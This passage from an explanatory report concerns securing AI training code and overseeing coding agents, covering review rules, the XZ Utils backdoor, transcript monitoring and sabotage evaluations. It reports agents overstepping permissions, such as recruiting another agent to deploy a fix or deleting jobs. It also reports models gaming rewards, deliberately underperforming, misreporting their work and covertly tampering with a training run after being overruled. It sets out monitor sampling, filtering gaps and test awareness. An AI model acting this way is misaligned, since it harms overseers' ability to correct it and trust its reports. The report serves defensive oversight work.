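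Narrowing the search works better. Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 changes touch the optimizer, the reward code or the checkpoint loader, where the developer most fears tampering. If the tampered change is among them, the reviewer raises on average five false alarms for every four catches. People could also read all 100 carefully, whether or not the reviewer flags them.

### Rules that work without spotting the flaw

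Keeping changes small is the simplest of these rules. Anthropic's AI reviewer reported an average of 7.5 issues in pull requests of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 in those under 50 lines. That is fewer than one issue per 130 lines in the large changes and more than one per 100 lines in the small ones. Large changes may contain more routine code, or reviewers may read them less thoroughly. However, two small changes can each be correct and still cause a fault together. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) found that review tools catch few defects whose evidence emerges over several rounds of discussion and revision. When an agent submits a series of related changes, someone should also review the combined result.

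Sensitive files need named owners. Anthropic advises customers who use its AI reviewer to require approval from a code owner, a person responsible for the files being changed, before any change merges. In training infrastructure, the sensitive files include the optimizer, loss and reward code, data filters, checkpoint loaders, and the tests and monitoring rules that check them. A second approver helps only if both people read the change.

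An agent should not approve its own work, and developers have to define "its own" broadly. One of Anthropic's agents investigates production incidents and may propose a fix, but has no permission to deploy it. After a model upgrade, this agent messaged another Claude agent on Slack, unprompted, and asked it to push the fix. Human review stopped the change, as Anthropic had intended. Clinton concludes that an agent's permissions have to include whatever it can get other agents to do. A rule requiring approval from a different account would not have been enough, because the second agent had its own.

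According to paddo, the Claude Code team never counts an agent's approval as a person's, but it aims to merge most pull requests with at most one person involved, who may be the author. When that person is the author, nobody independent looks at the code. That may be acceptable for a button in an app, but somebody other than the engineer who asked the agent for more speed should approve a change to the optimizer, because that engineer has a reason to like the result.

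Configuration should go through the same checks as code. If an agent can set the learning rate or data mixture when it launches a job, the most important decision in the run may never appear in a pull request. Developers can keep these settings in the repository, require the same approvals as for code, and attach the experiments that support each value. The launch system can then block large runs that use unmerged settings or code. This would also close much of the gap in reviewing research code, because researchers could experiment freely in small runs but their code would have to pass review before it could be used to train a model for release.

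Short training runs can test each change to any of these files. An automatic job could run the ten-step comparison of old and new code for every change that should not affect the results. For a change that should affect them, the author could state beforehand which numbers will change and by roughly how much. A claim such as "only the attention gradients change, by less than 0.01%" is easy to check, and an unexpected difference in the normalization weights would stand out. The job should run under an account that the agent can't use, with test batches that include short documents, masked tokens and refusals.

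### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. In early 2024, releases 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a backdoor that could let whoever held a certain cryptographic key control some servers through SSH, the usual program for logging in to a remote machine. The backdoor came from a contributor using the name Jia Tan, who had submitted useful work for more than two years and had become one of the project's maintainers. Jia Tan could therefore approve changes and sign releases, and the signatures on the harmful releases were valid.

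The main part of the backdoor was hidden in binary files that looked like test data for the compression tools. The build instruction that activated it was in the downloadable release but not in the public repository, so reading the source code would not have revealed the whole backdoor. Another harmful change was visible in the code. A stray full stop kept a small test program from compiling, so some builds treated a security feature as unavailable and left it out. Nobody noticed this during review, but a test that checked whether the feature was switched on in the finished software would have exposed it.

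Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024 while running unrelated performance tests. He noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual, and he traced the delay to XZ Utils. He published a warning on March 29, before the compromised releases had reached most stable versions of Linux. No reviewer had caught the problem, and it could have spread much further if Freund had ignored the delay or if the backdoor had run slightly faster.

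Several of the rules above would have made the attack harder. Requiring a second approver for build files would have prevented one person from deciding alone. Building the release from the repository and comparing it with the published one would have exposed the extra instruction. In training infrastructure, data shards, checkpoints and compiled kernels are as unreadable as those binary test files, so developers should generate them from reviewed source wherever they can. Freund's discovery is also a reason to investigate small, unexplained changes in speed after a merge, even when all the tests pass.

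### Whether people still need to understand the code

Freund could trace a half-second delay into the code of another project, XZ Utils, because people can still read and understand it. Anthropic's engineers argue that this kind of understanding matters less than it did. They would rather ask what could go wrong and which check would catch it than whether a human read the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that they also claim nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase.

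This position has considerable merit. No team could read 30,000 changes a day, and even before AI, no single person understood every part of a large codebase. A developer who needs to know how one part works can ask Claude to explain it. A tired reviewer who glances at 1,000 lines and approves them adds little safety, and Anthropic's figures suggest that many pull requests used to be reviewed this way.

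But claudenews (2026) replies in *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head* that even if people can get by without completely understanding the code, someone may still need to. If Claude writes the code, reviews it and explains it, people have trouble noticing when Claude is confidently wrong. The team's own experience partly supports this objection. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of AI review overnight, and the reviewer spent most of its effort on existing code. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. This limit helps with endless reviews, but it doesn't make the reviewer better at catching wrong explanations.

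The team's approach depends on someone noticing faults and reverting them. That works for most of a coding tool but much less well for training code, where the weight-decay fault could stay in place for years while every model still worked. No one will write a test for that fault unless somebody knows that normalization weights are exempt from weight decay, and why. Training teams therefore need people who understand the few parts where a silent error would matter most, even if agents handle the rest. Before a merge, a developer can check this understanding by asking the code owner to predict which weights will change in the short test run. If the owner can't predict this or gets it wrong, they should not approve the change yet.

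## Monitoring the agents and testing them for sabotage

A pull request shows what an agent changed, but not what it did before making the change. Suppose an agent raises the tolerance of a kernel test from 0.001 to 0.01 and explains that the old limit was too strict for 16-bit arithmetic. A reviewer could easily accept that explanation. The agent's transcript, the full record of its work, might show that the agent's kernel had just failed the test three times and that the agent never measured the rounding noise.

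A transcript contains the commands an agent ran and their output, the files and web pages it read, and the reasoning it wrote. For an agent that operates training jobs, the transcript may be the only evidence of what it did, because actions such as restarting from an older checkpoint don't change any code. A transcript can also distinguish between causes that look alike in the finished model. For example, if an agent dropped the refusal examples because it followed instructions on a web page, the transcript includes that page.

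In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an agent running outside the company's monitoring had deleted a large number of jobs, and that people found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no record of the agent's activity.

### How far to trust stated reasons

Commands and their output are good evidence if a separate system logs them and the agent can't edit the log. Written reasoning is weaker evidence, because a model can leave out what influenced it. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning text is complete. It claims only that a model that needs many steps of thought has to write most of them down, so a complicated plan would probably leave traces. Deliberately doing a job badly takes few steps, though, and might leave no trace. In one test, researchers replaced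 Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. Its performance did not suffer, so the exact wording was not carrying hidden information, at least in mathematics.

A model can also give reasons that don't hold up. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the situation in simulation. The model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A monitor should therefore not clear an action just because the agent gave a reason for it.

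Asking the agent afterwards is of limited help. In another UK AISI study on cheating in security tests, models rarely admitted what they had done and did not flag it in their reasoning, according to The Decoder. UK AISI used an automated monitor to find the cheating and checked the monitor against examples that people had identified, but it still treats the counts as lower bounds.

### How Anthropic reviews transcripts

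The most detailed public account of transcript review is the one Anthropic published in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 does the first reading, after the agent has acted. One version of this monitor sees only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning, and a second version also sees the conversation that led up to it. The second reads a random quarter of the actions taken through the company's most common agent software. That covers more than it seems to, because each reading includes earlier parts of the session. In a session with ten actions, the chance that the monitor samples at least one is

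$$1-0.75^{10}\approx 94\%$$

The second version of the monitor flags about 1% of ordinary traffic. A filtering stage removes about 95% of those flags, mostly common false positives, and summarizes the rest, with the most worrying cases first. Researchers then read about 50 transcripts a week and escalate some of them. If the monitor made 100,000 readings a week, for example, it would flag 1,000, the filter would leave 50, and researchers could read them all. If agent use then grew tenfold, either researchers would have to read 500 or the filter would have to discard a much larger share of the flags.

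People could not replace the first stage by reading outputs at random. Anthropic's pipeline found that Mythos Preview was dishonest about its reckless actions, or made them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of its outputs. Someone reading 50 random outputs a week would need about 190 years, on average, to find one.

Anthropic tested the stages separately, on small samples. Its staff produced five transcripts that imitated a misbehaving agent, and the current monitor flagged all five. It flagged five of seven real transcripts that showed reckless behaviour or a security risk, while an older version had flagged six. When researchers added the five imitations to a day's traffic, the filtering stage passed on four. That result is compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 99%, so the filter can catch such transcripts, but the sample is too small to show how often it does. The filter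 had also failed to pass on the two real mass deletions of cluster jobs. A METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system and found several new ones, though none as serious as those Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic has fixed some of them and withheld the details.

Coverage also had large gaps. In April, this monitoring reached only a minority of the agents running in sandboxes (isolated computing environments), and it left out reinforcement learning and most evaluations. Reinforcement learning had its own monitor, which Anthropic thought might miss rare incidents. By August 31, Anthropic had extended the review of transcripts to most other internal use of agents based on its leading models. It acknowledged that its earlier work had missed evaluations, for which it had generally run automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts.

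More monitoring coverage doesn't help if reviewers dismiss valid flags. Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month in spring 2026 and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could cheat. It later found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of these flags as false positives, which kept flawed tasks in training for longer. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A developer could also have a second person recheck a random sample of dismissed flags to estimate how often reviewers make this mistake.

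When review works, engineers can correct a model's behavior during training. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, which was still in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Engineers went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier, changed the environments and resumed training. They are unlikely to have found the problem from the loss curve, since the model was earning its rewards.

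Reading transcripts afterwards can't prevent harm that is quick and permanent. After the summer's security incidents, Anthropic added a classifier to its internal security evaluations that detects attempts to escape the test environment and blocks the command before it runs. It built a similar one for the riskier reinforcement learning environments.

### Would a model sabotage research?

Developers also want some evidence about a model before they give it access to a training cluster. Capability tests measure whether the model could do harm unnoticed if told to, while propensity tests measure whether it tries to without being told. The test in which Mythos Preview completed a hidden side task 3.8% of the time measured capability. A low score on that kind of test is reassuring even if the model is inclined to cause harm, provided that the score reflects its full ability.

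*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly and colleagues, UK AISI, 2026) tested the propensity of four Claude models to sabotage research. Each model played a research agent inside an AI company, using realistic coding software, and had to finish a whole task alone. The 297 scenarios differed in the purpose of the research, the method and whether the work threatened to replace the model doing it. Another model graded the transcripts, and people checked its findings.

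In the unprompted design, all four models had an opportunity to sabotage the work, and none did. The grader raised some alarms, but UK AISI's blog post of the same title attributes all of them to grader errors. Unlike earlier models, which often refused to help with safety research, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused. All four models sometimes left tasks partly done.

Finding zero cases in 297 trials is better evidence against frequent sabotage than against rare sabotage. If the trials were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to 1%. At that rate, agents that carried out 1,000 research tasks a week would sabotage ten of them.

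The continuation design starts later. Researchers had a different model produce a realistic attempt at sabotage, cut the record off at some point and gave it to the model under test as its own history. It could then report the problem, repair it or carry on:

| Model | Actively continued the sabotage | Presented the work as benign despite reasoning about sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7% | 65% |
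| Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5–8% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.7 (preview version) | 0% | No cases |

The last column covers only cases in which the model continued and the history it inherited already contained reasoning about sabotage. Mythos Preview's 65% is the more troubling of its two figures, because its final report alone would have misled a reader. The reasoning contained evidence that a monitor with access to it could have found. UK AISI doesn't know the cause. The error that exposed written reasoning to reward code does not explain this by itself, since it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

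This evidence is limited because the researchers put the bad behaviour there themselves, and a model that continues a half-finished act might never begin one. Kirk and colleagues treat the evidence as less direct. But an agent at a real company may take over a job that another agent started, and if the first agent loosened a check, the developer needs the second to report it.

### A simulated training pipeline

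Some other models behaved worse in a different scenario. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of a fictional training run. The agent learned from old messages that it had objected to the experiment and that the project's leader had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, in one of 20. Ten other models did not interfere in any of their 200 runs in total.

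In the case the researchers describe most fully, training finished normally and the agent reported success, but the job had loaded an input other than the approved one, so the intended change to the model never took place. When the leader asked whether the run had used the approved files, Gemini admitted that it had not. The launch system could have checked this by comparing the hash of each input with that of the approved version, without relying on the agent's honesty.

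Open interference was much more common. Every model blocked or altered at least two of its 20 runs without permission but told the team, and Opus 4.6 did this to 13. This is still tampering, but a team that knows about it can correct the run.

These rates don't show how often agents would interfere in ordinary work, because the researchers were searching for failures and had adjusted the scenario against certain models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5. A model with no covert cases in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%. The findings also conflict less with UK AISI's than they first appear to, because Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 showed no covert sabotage of their own in either study. The simulation also shows that an agent's objection to a task is a warning sign. A developer who overrules an agent's objection could reasonably give the task to someone else.

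### Audits of models trained to sabotage

If a test finds nothing, either the model is harmless or the test is poor. Researchers can tell these apart by trying the test on a model they know to be harmful. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic with five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They trained three to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and left two benign. They did not train the saboteurs to hide from an audit.

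An automated auditing agent produced about 2,100 test conversations and a report on each model. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the five models without knowing which was which. He classified all five correctly, which would happen one time in 32 by coin toss. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three sabotaging models and below 50% for each of the two benign ones.

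On its own, the automated agent identified only one saboteur, the one trained to do as much damage as possible. The agent had nearly always recognized sabotage in individual conversations from the other two, but its averages and summary didn't show this. Suppose that 20 of 2,000 conversations score 10 for bad behaviour and the rest score 2. The average is 2.08, which wouldn't look suspicious. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. The benign models also behaved erratically, which made the saboteurs harder to identify. All three saboteurs' scores would have stood out against those of the normal Sonnet 4.5.

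An automated audit report should therefore always include its worst examples, and someone should read them. The exercise is much less reassuring about a careful saboteur, because all three models sometimes did things that no honest mistake could explain, and some wrote down that they intended to do harm.

The model that Anthropic's audit missed and its monitoring caught introduced bugs into code only under particular conditions. These were plausible in real work but did not arise in the audit or in the company's use of its models at the time. Monitoring has an advantage here because it covers the agent's work under whatever conditions occur. Anthropic notes that a similar flaw in a real model would stay dormant until the company's use changed, perhaps through a new tool. A developer should therefore repeat the audit whenever agents get new software to work in, even if the model is the same.

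### When a model suspects a test

METR's worry about models that recognize a test also applies to UK AISI's evaluation. All four models could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked. Opus 4.7, the only one that never continued sabotage, also showed notably more unprompted awareness of being tested. The published results can't rule out that it was more careful because it suspected a test, though it may simply be better behaved.

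This problem is worse in newer models. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal state to judge whether awareness of a test shaped one of its choices. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that this happened in 43% of audit conversations with Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say how the choices changed, so readers can't tell whether the audit makes the model look slightly or much better than it is.

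A small experiment suggests that a model may cheat much less when told it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task measured agents' behaviour. With the line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 always believed it was being tested during evaluations, an evaluation on this task would understate its cheating about fivefold. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative and tested the line on only one task.

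Anthropic tried to remove Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested by suppressing the internal signals linked to it. The model then cooperated with harmful instructions somewhat more often, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. The company relies more heavily on monitoring real work, where there is no test to recognize. Real work seldom includes the extreme situations used in tests, however, so a developer needs both testing and monitoring.

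When a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is less informative, but the suspicion doesn't excuse bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting harmful actions as important evidence even when a model says it thinks the setting is simulated. Mythos 5 made the same claim to excuse its actions against real targets.

Monitoring real work may also get harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports, based on UK AISI's tests of unreleased models, that many properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

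### Deliberate underperformance and honest error

Someone can point to overt damage, such as a deleted dataset, but a single act of sandbagging looks like an ordinary mistake. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) finds that even complete records of research projects often don't reveal deliberate sabotage.

Occasionally the transcript does reveal it. During a test of research ability, Mythos Preview had several submissions with unfairly high scores and submitted a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious. The score alone would not have shown this. Anthropic found only one such transcript. In an earlier exercise, an automated auditor identified seven of ten models with planted quirks. One of the three models it missed did research passively and badly, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary lack of ability.

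The alternative is to look for a pattern over many tasks. Suppose an agent completes 70% of ordinary programming tasks and, because it holds back, only 65% of equally difficult tasks in safety research. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a developer would need this many tasks of each kind:

$$n=\frac{(0.70\times0.30+0.65\times0.35)\times(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.05^2}\approx 1{,}370$$

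About 90 tasks of each kind would reveal a fall from 70% to 50%. But this calculation assumes that the tasks are equally difficult, and safety research may be harder. The scenarios in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) suggest a way to control for that. Researchers kept the type of work the same but changed its stated purpose from safety to general research, and also removed the threat that the model might be replaced. If an agent wrote worse code only when the purpose was safety, difficulty would not explain it. The model might still recognize the comparison as a test. Treutlein and colleagues also say their automated auditors don't yet carry out this kind of investigation well.

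A developer can often find faults in training code without knowing whether the agent intended them. Comparing the code with a reference implementation reveals a wrong gradient, and a speed test reveals a slow data loader, whether the agent was careless or hostile. No similar test reveals promising experiments that an agent never proposed. To look for those, the developer can give the same research question to a person or an unrelated model and compare the suggestions.
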